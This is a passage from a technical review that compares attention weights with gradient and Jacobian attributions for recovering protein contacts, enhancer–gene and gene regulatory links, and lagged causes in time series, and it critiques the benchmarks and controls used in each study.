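Precision can be misleadingly high if the test proteins, or close relatives of them, were in the training data, because the network then doesn't have to generalise to unfamiliar sequences. To reduce this problem, Thorstenson began with 553 proteins from CAMEO, an ongoing benchmark for structure prediction, whose structures became public after the cutoff for ESM-2's training data. Only 56 had no match in the sequence database with at least 50% identical residues over most of their length. Of these, 39 were long enough to test, and Thorstenson used ten to select heads and the other 29 to evaluate those heads.

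On these proteins, the averaged heads scored 30 percentage points lower than on the older benchmark, and the Jacobian scored 36 points lower. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because the screened proteins may also be harder to predict. The two test sets also use different atoms to measure the distance between residues. In addition, a protein with no close match in the database probably has few known relatives, which would make its contacts hard to predict even for a network that had memorised nothing.

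Overlap also means something different here than in most benchmarks, because ESM-2 was trained on sequences without contacts. The network can instead memorise how residues vary together in a familiar family, which is the information alignment-based programs use. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this by masking a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, then gradually revealing the residues next to them. In one protein, ESM-2's contact head predicted no contacts between two helices when 13 neighbouring residues were visible on the outer side of each, and all of their contacts when 14 were visible. This jump suggests that the network has to recognise a stretch of sequence before it can predict what the stretch touches.

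Thorstenson argues that memorisation partly explains why the Jacobian beats the single head on the older benchmark. This is plausible, but results on a different set of proteins suggest that the Jacobian may simply do worse than attention on difficult or long proteins, whether or not they overlap with the training data. On up to 16 hard targets from the 2020 round of CASP, a competition in structure prediction, the averaged heads scored 0.166, the single head 0.145 and the Jacobian 0.103. These proteins were also longer, with 423 residues on average, and the Jacobian came last even though Thorstenson did not screen them for overlap.

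A larger screened set would help to separate these explanations. With 29 proteins, we can be fairly confident that the averaged heads beat the Jacobian on proteins of this kind, but not about the size of the difference. The screening also leaves in proteins that have the same fold as training proteins but different sequences.

### How much the labels matter

In this comparison, attention does better than the Jacobian only when proteins with known contacts are used to choose the heads. Thorstenson also tried two averages that use no known contacts. On the screened proteins, the average of all 660 heads had a precision of 0.163 and the average of the heads in the last 30% of layers had 0.303, both below the Jacobian's 0.369.

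However, selecting heads requires very few labels. With three labelled proteins, the selected heads were mostly the same as with 50, and just as precise on other proteins. Using 50 proteins to fit a more flexible method, a regression like Rao and colleagues', didn't help either. It scored 0.457 on the screened proteins, almost the same as the simple average. Needing labels is a minor drawback for proteins, because thousands of structures are public. It could be a serious obstacle in a field where nobody knows any of the true pairs, unless another method can supply approximate labels, as Gremlin did for Rao and colleagues.

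Labels might improve contact predictions from the Jacobian too. One could use the same ten proteins to learn which substitutions are most informative, instead of weighting every entry of a 20 × 20 block equally, but Thorstenson did not try this.

Selecting heads by their precision also optimises for recovering contacts, not for faithfulness to the model's computation. The ten heads match real contacts, but this doesn't prove that ESM-2's predictions depend on them. The Jacobian measures changes in the predictions directly, which makes it more suitable for studying the network. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) replaced ESM-2's internal vectors with simplified reconstructions and used the categorical Jacobian to check whether the contacts could still be recovered. Unlike attention weights, the Jacobian can reflect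 changes made after the layer that computes those weights.

### Left-to-right models

Both methods perform poorly on ProGen2, a family of protein models that predict each residue from the ones before it. Thorstenson tested two sizes, again using the version of the Jacobian based on last-layer vectors. For the larger model, with 6.4 billion parameters, precision on the older benchmark was 0.193 for the best single attention head, 0.112 for ten averaged heads and 0.056 for the Jacobian. For the smaller model, tested on 50 proteins from the same benchmark, the corresponding precisions were 0.033, 0.023 and 0.013.

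Half of the Jacobian is zero in these models, but as with attention weights, this alone doesn't change the ranking. Some of the fall could come from an offset. A left-to-right model uses the last vector at position j to predict the residue at j + 1, so a contact between i and j + 1 could appear in the score for i and j. Thorstenson describes no correction for this. The offset probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though, because a pair next to a true contact is often a contact too.

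Thorstenson suggests that networks may need to train with context from both sides of a residue to represent contacts this way, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Both models come from one family, which also differs from the others in its training data and design.

### Do the two methods find the same pairs?

Thorstenson reports a Jaccard index of about 0.59 between the top L/2 pairs from the averaged heads and the top L/2 pairs from the Jacobian, so the two lists share roughly 74% of their pairs. For a protein of 200 residues, each list would contain 100 pairs and about 74 would appear in both, whereas two random lists would share fewer than one on average.

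The Jacobian based on logits and the one based on last-layer vectors have almost the same precision on the older benchmark (0.733 and 0.732), and they share about 84% of their top pairs (a Jaccard index of 0.73). Attention and the Jacobian agree almost as well as these two versions do with each other. But much of this agreement would be expected from any two methods that find mostly real contacts. Thorstenson does not report how many of the unshared pairs are contacts, which would show whether the methods have different strengths or just make different errors.

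Thorstenson standardised the two methods' scores and added them to test whether the methods work better together. The combined ranking was no more precise than the averaged heads alone, and slightly less precise in the 3-billion-parameter model. Thorstenson concludes there is no evidence that the Jacobian contains information about contacts that the selected heads lack. However, the sum weighted both methods equally, and unequal weights might do better.

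Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if their results came from separate networks. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, renamed all the amino acids by a fixed code, under which every leucine might become a tryptophan, for example. Renaming an entire alignment this way preserves its statistics, and alignment-based models still find the same contacts. They gave ESM-2 the renamed versions of nine proteins and checked how many of its original top L/2 pairs remained in the top L/2, counting only pairs at least 12 positions apart.

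| Readout of ESM-2 (650M) | Random renaming | Renaming within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical Jacobian | 1.5% | 65.5% |
| Contact head, which uses attention | 2.8% | 79.3% |

With random renaming, both readouts lost nearly all of their original pairs. Batra and Keluskar conclude that precise contacts don't prove that a network infers them from how residues vary together. MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment as input, kept only 14.7% of its pairs when the entire alignment used the new names. This weakens the objection that the test is unfair to ESM-2 because it can't infer the code from a single renamed sequence, while alignment-based models are fitted to the renamed data. The contact head and the Jacobian are computed from the same network, so they can be wrong on the same proteins.

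## Gene regulation from DNA and expression models

In gene regulation, the known pairs come from experiments that switch off a gene or another stretch of DNA and measure which genes respond. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) does this without cutting the DNA. Cells copy genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA copied from a gene is its expression. Copying starts at the gene's promoter, but expression also depends on enhancers, stretches of DNA that can raise it from hundreds of thousands of letters away. DNA folds, so an enhancer can touch a distant promoter. A protein called CTCF helps hold the folds in place, and its binding sites often mark the borders between regions that mostly fold onto themselves. Genes also regulate each other through the proteins they encode, and these directed links make up a regulatory network.

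A DNA model can rank positions by their relevance to a gene, and an expression model can rank genes by their relevance to another gene. CRISPRi can test both rankings, but it doesn't separate direct from indirect effects. If gene A regulates B and B regulates C, silencing A changes C too.

### Enhancers in Enformer and later sequence models

Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, introduced Enformer, a network that takes about 200,000 letters of DNA (200 kb) and predicts thousands of measurements along it, including gene expression in many types of cell. They scored candidate enhancers in several ways:

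- gradient times input, for the predicted expression at the gene's start in K562, a line of leukaemia cells
- attention weights from the gene's start to the enhancer, averaged over all layers and heads
- in silico mutagenesis, which changes the letters of the sequence and records how the prediction changes

They then tested such scores on two CRISPRi studies that had silenced more than 10,000 candidate enhancers in K562 cells. Enformer's scores identified the true enhancers better than an earlier network's scores at almost every distance from the gene. Enformer's scores also did about as well as the ABC score, which was designed for this task and uses measurements of DNA contacts and enhancer activity.

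Scores specific to K562 did better than scores shared by all cell types. Attention weights are shared, because Enformer computes them once and uses them for every cell type's prediction. An enhancer active in blood but not in liver has the same attention weight for both, though its gradient can differ. Ding and colleagues objected to attention in translation for a similar reason, which was that the weights can't depend on which French word comes next.

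Attention was more practical for studying the borders between folded regions, since gradients for Enformer's thousands of outputs would have taken far more computation. Avsec and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 1,500 sequences centred on a border. Compared with random sequences, these had more attention to the border and less across it. This is consistent with DNA making fewer contacts across a border, but it doesn't show that Enformer's predictions depend on these weights.

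Enformer also uses distant enhancers less than its long input suggests. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, masked the outer parts of the input and measured how well Enformer still predicted expression. With only about 1,000 letters around the gene's start, Enformer explained two thirds of the variation that it explains with the full input. The outer two thirds of the input added only about 1%, although they contain about a quarter of the validated enhancers within Enformer's range. Poor recovery of distant enhancers may therefore be due to the network rather than the scoring method.

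Ranking enhancer–gene pairs by distance alone is a strong baseline. Karollus and colleagues found that most validated enhancers lie close to their gene, unlike the candidates that failed validation. *CREaTor* (2023), a later network, ranks the pairs by attention. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.834 on pairs tested with CRISPR. Adjusting the attention scores for distance raised it to 0.843.

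### Attention and gradients in the Central Dogma Transformer

*Central Dogma Transformer* (Ota, 2026) compares the rankings from input gradients and attention weights. Its network, CDT, predicts how much a gene's expression changes when CRISPRi silences an enhancer. CDT uses Enformer's internal vectors for 896 positions around the enhancer and fixed vectors for 2,360 genes and their proteins. Each position covers 128 DNA letters, so the window extends about 57 kb to either side of the enhancer. CDT's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.50 on 996 enhancer–gene pairs whose enhancers were not in the training data.

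Ota scored each DNA position by attention, using the weights from the gene to that position in the layer that connects the two, averaged over eight heads. The gradient score was the L2 norm of the derivatives of the predicted effect with respect to the position's vector. Over 100 enhancer–gene pairs, the top 20 positions by attention and the top 20 by gradient had 2.2 positions in common on average. This overlap is low, but about five times the 20²/896 ≈ 0.45 positions expected by chance.

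Some of the overlap beyond chance may not be specific to the individual enhancers. The attention weights hardly varied between samples, so the 100 comparisons are far from independent. If both methods tend to rank the same parts of the window highly whatever the enhancer, their lists will overlap more than random lists would. Comparing the attention ranking for one enhancer with the gradient ranking for another could test this.

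The weights were also nearly equal across positions, each close to 1/896, or 0.0011. To make any preference visible in a plot, Ota sharpened them with a temperature of 0.3, which raises each weight to the power 3.3 and rescales the results. A position with 10% more weight than another then appears to have 37% more. The weight profiles of different genes correlated at more than 0.99, so this attention layer contains almost no information about which gene a position regulates.

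The attention peaks were 30 kb from the enhancer on average, and 82% of them were within 50 kb. Random peaks would be about as close, since a position chosen at random from this window is 29 kb from the centre on average, and 87% of positions lie within 50 kb. Ota points out that the observed distances are consistent with typical distances between enhancers and promoters, but this could therefore be due to chance.

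CDT's structure offers several possible reasons for the low overlap. For a single head, the attention weight is a factor in the derivative, but a factor that is almost the same everywhere can't determine the ranking. Information from the DNA also reaches the output directly, through the gene vectors, and through the protein vectors. The gradient covers all three paths, but the direct path bypasses the attention layer that Ota ranked. Two self-attention layers also mix the DNA positions before that layer. The comparison is therefore between one layer's weights and the whole network's sensitivity, and it doesn't show how attention combined across CDT's layers would compare with the gradient.

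### The FNDC5 enhancer

Ota examined the pair with the largest measured effect, an enhancer 726 kb from the gene FNDC5. The position with the largest gradient was 56.7 kb from the enhancer, toward the gene, and coincided with a known CTCF site. The attention peak was 47.4 kb from the enhancer, on the side away from the gene. In Hi-C data, which measure how often stretches of DNA touch each other in the cell, the enhancer and FNDC5 were in contact more often than expected at that distance, and both lay in the same folded region. Ota suggests that the CTCF site at the gradient peak helps bring them together.

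This example is weak evidence for gradients over attention, because the attention peak also fell on a CTCF site, next to an element that looks like an enhancer. A peak at a CTCF site may also be weak evidence about FNDC5. Enformer's training data include maps of CTCF binding, so its vectors probably mark these sites already, and both methods could pick them out for that reason. Ota acknowledges that the contributions of Enformer and CDT are hard to separate.

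The gradient peak is also only about five positions from the edge of the window. Networks can behave oddly near the edge of their input, where context is missing on one side. Moving the window by 10 or 20 kb and recalculating the gradients would test for an edge effect. If the peak stayed at the same place in the genome, an edge effect would be unlikely.

The Hi-C data support contact between the enhancer and the gene but don't show that this CTCF site causes it. CRISPRi had already shown that the enhancer affects FNDC5, so contact was likely wherever the gradient peaked. Ota notes that researchers would have to disrupt the CTCF site to test its role. With only one example, chosen for its large effect, we also can't tell how often the top gradient position is worth testing.

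In a later version of the network, CTCF sites tended to receive high attention. Ota (2026), in *Central Dogma Transformer III*, centred the DNA window on each of 28 genes and took the 10% of positions with the most attention. For the 27 genes with CTCF sites in their window, these positions contained on average 8.59 times as many sites as expected by chance. For 14 genes, they contained all the sites, which gives the maximum possible enrichment of 10. The gradient-based score had a correlation of only 0.443 with CTCF binding, and Ota could test it on just two genes. These results make it hard to argue from the FNDC5 example that gradients, rather than attention, find CTCF sites. They don't show that attention is better, because Ota evaluated the two methods with different measures and on different numbers of genes.

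Ota also found that high-attention positions contacted the promoter 1.30 times as often as random positions did, and the ratio was above 1 for 16 of 25 genes. The result was significant in one test (p = 0.020) but not in another (p = 0.088). Contacts become rarer with distance, so the ratio could exceed 1 simply because high-attention positions tend to be closer to the promoter. Comparing them with random positions at the same distances would rule this out.

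### Gene networks in the second version

In *Central Dogma Transformer II* (CDT-II), Ota (2026) moved from enhancers to links between genes. The model takes as input the DNA around a silenced site and the expression of 2,361 genes in a single cell. For each gene, it predicts the log fold change, the logarithm of the ratio of the gene's expression in that cell to its average in unperturbed cells. Ota trained it on K562 cells from a CRISPRi experiment and held back all the cells for five target genes.

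One of the five is GFI1B, which regulates other genes during the development of blood cells. Ota ranked all 2,361 genes by the attention weight from GFI1B and, separately, by how much they changed when CRISPRi silenced GFI1B. Of the top 100 genes by attention, 28 were also among the 100 most affected by the silencing, and 72 were not. The expected overlap by chance is 100²/2361 ≈ 4.2 genes, so the lists shared about 6.6 times as many as random lists would.

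The direction of the weights is also surprising, because a weight from GFI1B to another gene controls how much information moves from that gene into GFI1B's vector, whereas the experiment measures GFI1B's effect on the other gene. The weights may therefore reflect which genes tend to vary together, a relationship that has no direction.

For gradients, Ota calculated the Jacobian of the predicted changes with respect to the expression inputs. The score of input gene i, called gradient importance, is

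GI(i) = (1/100) Σⱼ |∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the expression of gene i, yⱼ is the predicted change of gene j, and the sum runs over the 100 genes that changed most in the experiment. Across all 2,361 genes, this score correlated with the measured effect sizes at 0.82 on average, and at 0.76 to 0.86 for the individual targets.

These results compare each method with the experiment, so they don't measure how well attention and gradients agree with each other. They also don't show which method recovers more, because the measures and targets differ. The attention result is a top-100 overlap for one target, while the gradient result is a Pearson correlation over the full list for five targets.

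Gradient importance is also a score for a single gene, not a pair. Each Jacobian entry scores a pair, but averaging over 100 outputs removes the information about which output depends on which input, as with Maiorca and colleagues' token totals.

The formula does not single out the silenced gene among the inputs. To test whether the Jacobian recovers GFI1B's targets, one would rank the output genes j by |∂yⱼ/∂x|, where x is GFI1B's expression, and compare that ranking with the experiment. This kind of test is possible only for GFI1B and CD52, because the other three silenced genes (TFRC, CD44 and TNFSF9) are not among the 2,361 input genes, so CDT-II has no derivative with respect to their expression.

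Ota did try something closer to a pair score, setting a gene's expression to zero and recording the predicted changes, but the correlation with the experiment was only about 0.07. Ota argues that this is because zero expression is far outside the training data, while a gradient describes small changes within it. That may be part of the reason, and it is a known weakness of deletion. But the simulated knockdown also measures what one particular gene does to the others, while gradient importance measures which inputs matter in general. The gap between 0.82 and 0.07 therefore doesn't show that derivatives are better than deletions at recovering regulatory links. It could also mean that CDT-II learned very little about the links of individual genes.

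### Rankings that ignore which gene was silenced

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested how much of such results are possible without information about pairs. The main experiments used Geneformer, a Transformer pretrained on the expression profiles of millions of cells, and data from CRISPRi experiments that silenced hundreds of genes one at a time. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked all other genes by their attention score with it and calculated the AUROC for picking out the genes that changed.

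The alternative was to rank genes by simple statistics from unperturbed cells, such as the variance of their expression. A gene's variance in these cells is the same whichever gene is silenced, so this ranking can't contain information about regulatory pairs. The table shows the AUROC for K562 and RPE1, a retinal cell line.

| Ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score with the silenced gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
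| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average expression and share of zeros | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Variance alone did much better than attention, and adding attention to the gene-level statistics did not improve results. The experiment used about 560,000 gene pairs in K562 and 3.8 million in RPE1, enough to detect even a small improvement. More flexible models and stricter ways of splitting the data gave essentially the same result.

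Comparing an AUROC of 0.70 only with the chance level of 0.5 can overstate recovery. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and variable genes are more likely to pass a threshold for having changed, so a score can do well just by ranking these genes highly every time. The problem of items that score high with everything therefore affects recovery as much as agreement.

To reduce the problem, Kendiukhov matched each affected gene with five unaffected genes of similar average expression, variance and share of zeros. The AUROC for attention fell to 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1. Attention still separated the two groups slightly but again added nothing to a prediction from the gene-level statistics.

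Attention clearly outperformed correlation in RPE1, did about equally well in K562, and did worse (0.55 against 0.65) in a K562 experiment that activated genes instead of silencing them. Kendiukhov concludes that attention did better in RPE1 because it is a better proxy for the gene-level statistics, not because it captures more regulation. Someone who compared only the two pair scores in RPE1 could easily have concluded that attention does capture more regulation.

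Attention weights seem to contain some information about known regulatory pairs. In one late layer of Geneformer, they recovered pairs from TRRUST, a database of published regulatory links, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for correlation, but only 175 pairs were available for this test. In another test on TRRUST, Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that gene-level statistics could predict. The AUROC then fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for attention, but only from 0.63 to 0.62 for correlation.

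Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads to test whether the heads that best recovered TRRUST pairs mattered for ranking affected genes. Switching off the top 50 of 324 heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. Both drops are tiny, so they are better evidence that the information is spread over many heads than that the random heads matter more.

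Using the value vectors didn't help either. Kendiukhov scored each gene pair by the cosine similarity between the heads' outputs for the two genes, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.587. But this score measures whether two genes receive similar mixtures of information, not how much one gene contributes to the other, so it doesn't test the value weighting that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed.

Adding data could improve recovery by one measure and worsen it by another. Kendiukhov scored the recovery of TRRUST pairs from scGPT, another Transformer for expression data, as the number of cells increased from 200 to 1,000. Recovery among the top-ranked pairs fell in all nine runs, while the AUROC over the full ranking rose.

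Kendiukhov points out that these experiments lacked a positive control, which would be a pair score known to capture causal links that the tests could have confirmed. Genes whose expression changes after CRISPRi are not necessarily direct targets of the silenced gene. The experiments also did not include gradients, so we don't know whether derivatives of Geneformer's outputs would add anything to the gene-level statistics.

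### Could variance explain the 0.82?

There are several reasons to suspect that the correlation between gradient importance and effect size in CDT-II has the same cause. Both measures assign one number to each gene, so any property that makes a gene both influential in the network and prone to change in the experiment would produce a correlation, even if the network has not learned which genes regulate which.

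Variance is a particularly likely candidate because Ota defines effect size as the mean absolute log fold change across perturbed cells. The wording suggests that the absolute value is taken in each cell before averaging. If so, noise increases the effect size instead of cancelling out. For example, with normally distributed noise, a gene that CRISPRi doesn't affect at all, but whose log fold change has a standard deviation of 1 between cells, has an effect size of 0.80. A gene with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a real drop of 0.3 has an effect size of only 0.31.

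The training task may also give variable genes large gradients. CDT-II predicts

yᵢ = log₂((xᵢ + 1)/(mᵢ + 1))

for each gene i, where xᵢ is the gene's expression in the perturbed cell and mᵢ is its average in unperturbed cells. But xᵢ is also one of the inputs, and mᵢ is a constant that the network can learn. A network could therefore make perfect predictions by taking the logarithm of each input and subtracting a constant. Ota argues that the task forces CDT-II to learn which genes influence which, but this solution needs no knowledge of regulation at all.

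CDT-II can't copy every gene exactly, because it compresses the whole cell into one vector before predicting. Training minimises squared error, which favours keeping the most information about the genes that vary most, so these genes would tend to have large derivatives. If this is roughly what happens, gradient importance would be correlated with variance, and variance with effect size. It would also help explain why the simulated knockdown failed, since setting one gene to zero would mostly change the predictions for that gene and for genes that usually vary with it.

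This explanation is a hypothesis. Ota's alternative is that genes that respond strongly also tend to be regulatory hubs. Ota correctly notes that CDT-II received no labels for which inputs are influential, so the correlation isn't built directly into the training. But variance could produce the correlation without such labels.

Ota doesn't report how the gradient importance rankings for the five targets correlate, which would be a basic check of whether they differ. The rankings may well be similar, because the expression input is the same average of unperturbed cells for every target. Only the DNA input and the choice of the 100 output genes differ between targets. If the same genes change most for several targets, even the 100 outputs will overlap.

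A result from the third version also supports this, though only for one gene. Ota calculated the derivative of each surface protein's predicted level with respect to CD52 expression, once with average unperturbed cells as input and once with cells in which CRISPRi had silenced CD52. The two sets of derivatives had a correlation of 0.939 across 65 proteins. Ota presents this as an advantage, because one could study a gene's effects without a new experiment. The correlation shows that the derivatives depend little on whether the cell is perturbed, but not that they are correct.

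The most detailed application of CDT-II relies on the rankings being different. Ota lists the 30 genes with the highest gradient importance for TFRC, a gene that cells need to take up iron, and links 24 of them to known consequences of iron shortage or of blocking the TFRC protein. The 30 scores are close together, ranging from 0.0368 to 0.0288. These consequences fall into broad categories, including RNA processing and protein quality control, so one could probably link many genes to at least one of them. If the list for GFI1B contained mostly the same genes, the explanation involving iron would have little to do with TFRC. Giving an expert the two lists without labels would be a useful test.

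The quickest way to settle the question about the 0.82 correlation would be to swap the targets, correlating gradient importance for GFI1B with the effect sizes for TFRC, and so on for every other mismatched pair. If the swapped correlations were also around 0.8, gradient importance would mostly identify genes that change under any perturbation. If they were much lower, it would contain information about the individual targets. A further check would be to rank the genes by their variance in unperturbed cells and test whether gradient importance adds any information to that ranking.

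The 28 shared genes in the attention test need the same controls, because CDT-II's attention weights from a gene unrelated to GFI1B might recover nearly as many of the genes that respond to GFI1B. Applying the average-product correction before ranking would remove most of this effect.

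## Causal graphs from time series

Researchers who simulate time series write the equations that generate the data, so they know every direct cause. This lets them score a method on direct causes alone, whereas CRISPRi experiments mix direct and indirect effects. They train a network to forecast the next values, then check whether its gradients or attention weights recover the direct causes in the equations.

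### Lagged causes and the F1 score

Suppose hourly measurements of rainfall (R), the river level upstream (U) and the river level downstream (D) follow these equations:

Rₜ = noise

Uₜ = 0.5Uₜ₋₁ + 0.8Rₜ₋₁ + noise

Dₜ = 0.7Uₜ₋₂ + noise

Each term on the right is a lagged cause and corresponds to an edge in the causal graph. This graph has three edges: U to U and R to U at a lag of one hour, and U to D at a lag of two hours. With lags of up to three hours, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible edges. Rain also changes the downstream level three hours later, but only through the upstream level, so it is not a direct cause.

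Suppose a method proposes these four edges:

| Proposed edge | Lag (hours) | In the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| R to U | 1 | Yes |
| U to U | 1 | Yes |
| U to D | 1 | No, the lag is 2 |
| R to D | 3 | No, the effect is indirect |

Two of the four proposed edges are correct, so precision is 0.5. The method found two of the three true edges, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here. It equals 1 only if the method finds every true edge and proposes no others.

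### When derivatives identify causes

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove a theorem that links derivatives to lagged causes. Let y be the next value of one variable, x the past values of all variables within some window, and xⱼ one of those past values. They define

H = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂xⱼ)²]

where p(y | x) is the probability density of y given the past and E is the average over the data. Under four assumptions, xⱼ is a direct cause of y exactly when H is greater than zero.

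If the noise is normal with constant variance σ², H is the average squared derivative of the expected value of y, divided by σ². In the river example, where y is the downstream level and the noise variance is 1, H is 0.7² = 0.49 for the upstream level two hours earlier and zero for the rain three hours earlier, which adds nothing to the forecast once the upstream level is included.

The four assumptions are:

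- *Conditional exogeneity.* There can be unmeasured influences on y, but given the direct causes of y, they must be independent of all the other inputs. This rules out most hidden common causes.
- *No instantaneous effects.* Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect. If rain raised the river within the same hour, hourly data would violate this.
- *Lag coverage.* The window is long enough to include every direct cause.
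- *Faithfulness*, in a different sense from the faithfulness of a pair score. Every direct cause must make a difference to the distribution of y. An input that only flips the sign of noise that is symmetric around zero would be a cause, but the distribution of y would be the same without it.

There are also technical conditions, one of which is that every combination of input values within some range must be possible.

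The proof has three steps:

1. An average of squares is zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere. H is therefore zero exactly when the distribution of y doesn't depend on xⱼ, given the other inputs.
2. If xⱼ is not a direct cause, conditional exogeneity implies that the distribution of y depends only on the direct causes, so H is zero.
3. If xⱼ is a direct cause, faithfulness implies that the distribution of y changes with xⱼ even when the other inputs stay fixed, so H is positive.

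### From the true distribution to a trained network

The theorem is about the true distribution of the data and is not specific to Transformers. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues estimate H from a trained network, which requires several approximations.

The network is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns only the expected value of y. If an input changes the size of the noise in y but not the average of y, H is positive, but the derivative of the forecast with respect to that input is zero. The method would miss this cause even with unlimited data.

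They also use relevance propagation instead of plain derivatives. Their score is the average absolute value of the input multiplied by a modified derivative. This kind of score can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its terms, as You and colleagues showed, so a proof about derivatives does not automatically apply to it.

A trained network's scores are almost never exactly zero, so turning them into edges requires a rule. Wang and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring inputs for each variable. This selects k causes for every variable, even one that has none, such as rainfall in the river example.

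As a check on the relevance scores, each input was changed by one standard deviation. The resulting changes in the forecasts correlated strongly with the scores. This is good evidence that the scores reflect which inputs the network depends on, but the network could still depend on the wrong inputs.

### How well gradients recover simulated graphs

The basic simulation has ten variables, lags of up to five steps and an average of about three causes per variable. The network is a four-layer Transformer in which each variable at each time step is a separate token. Wang and colleagues compared it with several standard methods. PCMCI tests whether two variables are still related once others are held fixed, DYNOTEARS fits a linear model with a penalty on the number of edges, and VAR-LiNGAM fits a linear model that relies on non-normal noise. The table shows F1 scores.

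| Simulated system | Transformer with relevance scores | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Neural-network functions, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Neural-network functions, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

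The Transformer had an average F1 of 0.62 over all the simulations, and the next best method had 0.37, but on linear systems the Transformer was no better than the best linear method. Its advantage on nonlinear systems is partly due to the choice of competitors, since DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM assume linear relationships and this version of PCMCI uses partial correlations, which measure linear relationships. Two neural-network methods, TCDF and NTS-NOTEARS, aren't limited to linear relationships, but they also did poorly on most nonlinear systems.

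The top-k rule gave the Transformer another advantage. The precision and error counts imply that k was 3, the average number of causes Wang and colleagues set in the simulator. Someone with real data wouldn't know this number. In the linear system with ten variables, the rule proposed 30 edges when there were only about 27 to find. The Transformer found all of them, so its F1 of 0.95 is as high as any ranking could get with this rule.

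The method also needs a lot of data, especially if the causes change over time. When the simulated series switched between two linear graphs, F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 time steps to 0.79 with a million. With ten graphs, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25.

For a benchmark based on air quality, traffic and medical data, Wang and colleagues used a simpler Transformer with one layer and one head, and penalised large numbers of nonzero gradients. They compared it with a two-layer network without attention, which had a higher AUROC for air quality (0.91 against 0.87) and medical data (0.87 against 0.72) but a lower one for traffic (0.63 against 0.70). This fits the theorem, which requires a good forecast but not a particular kind of network.

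### Attention in one layer and in four

Wang and colleagues also built graphs from raw attention scores, using one-layer and four-layer networks. The attention graphs from the one-layer networks were much more accurate than those from the four-layer networks, and closer to the graphs from relevance scores. In the four-layer networks, attention revealed little about the causes. They show these results in a chart without F1 values.

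Mixing between positions probably explains the difference, since a one-layer network computes its attention weights before any mixing. The experiment used raw attention, so rollout or value weighting might recover more from the deeper networks.

A one-layer network would make the attention weights easier to interpret, but when Wang and colleagues used relevance scores to recover causes, four-layer networks were more accurate on nonlinear systems and long lags. The four-layer networks also forecast better, although their attention weights were less informative.

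*CausalFormer* (2024) gives F1 values for a similar comparison. Its network has one attention layer, with weights that connect whole series instead of single time steps, and a set of learned filters that cover the different lags. The paper compared four ways of scoring edges on simulated brain scans from 28 networks of brain regions:

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and filter weights | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
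| Size of the gradient | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Relevance multiplied by the size of the gradient | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Attention and gradients recovered about the same share of the true edges, but attention produced more false ones. The difference in F1 is small compared with the standard deviation across simulations, which was about 0.17 for both methods. The gradients were taken with respect to the attention and filter weights, like those of Maka and colleagues for translation, not with respect to the inputs.

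In *Transforming Causality*, Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) used a four-layer Transformer and measured its sensitivity with finite differences. They raised and lowered each input by 0.05, on a scale where most values lie between 0 and 1, and recorded the difference between the two forecasts. They averaged these differences over the training data and kept every edge that scored at least 15% of the highest score for its target. Unlike a top-k rule, this threshold lets variables have different numbers of causes.

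| Simulated data | CausalFormer | Four-layer network with finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structures with 3 or 4 variables | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Lorenz-96 climate model | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Brain scans | 0.66 | 0.80 |

These F1 scores show that one can recover causes from a deep network without using its attention weights. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from finite differences, because the network and the rule for choosing edges changed too.

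Some recent methods still use attention but design the network around it. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) makes each series a token, so each attention weight connects two series. *CausalMoE* (2026) also computes attention across series, but defines the edges by the nonzero entries of a learned matrix. Training pushes many of these entries to exactly zero, whereas softmax weights are always positive. Both methods look for Granger causality, where the past of one series improves the forecast of another. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) warns that attention weights alone don't test for Granger causality and can change with the input even when the network's parameters are fixed.

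### Hidden common causes

Gradients give false edges when an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones at different lags. Suppose a flu outbreak of size Z, which nobody records, raises school absences (X) one week later and hospital admissions (Y) two weeks later:

Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + noise

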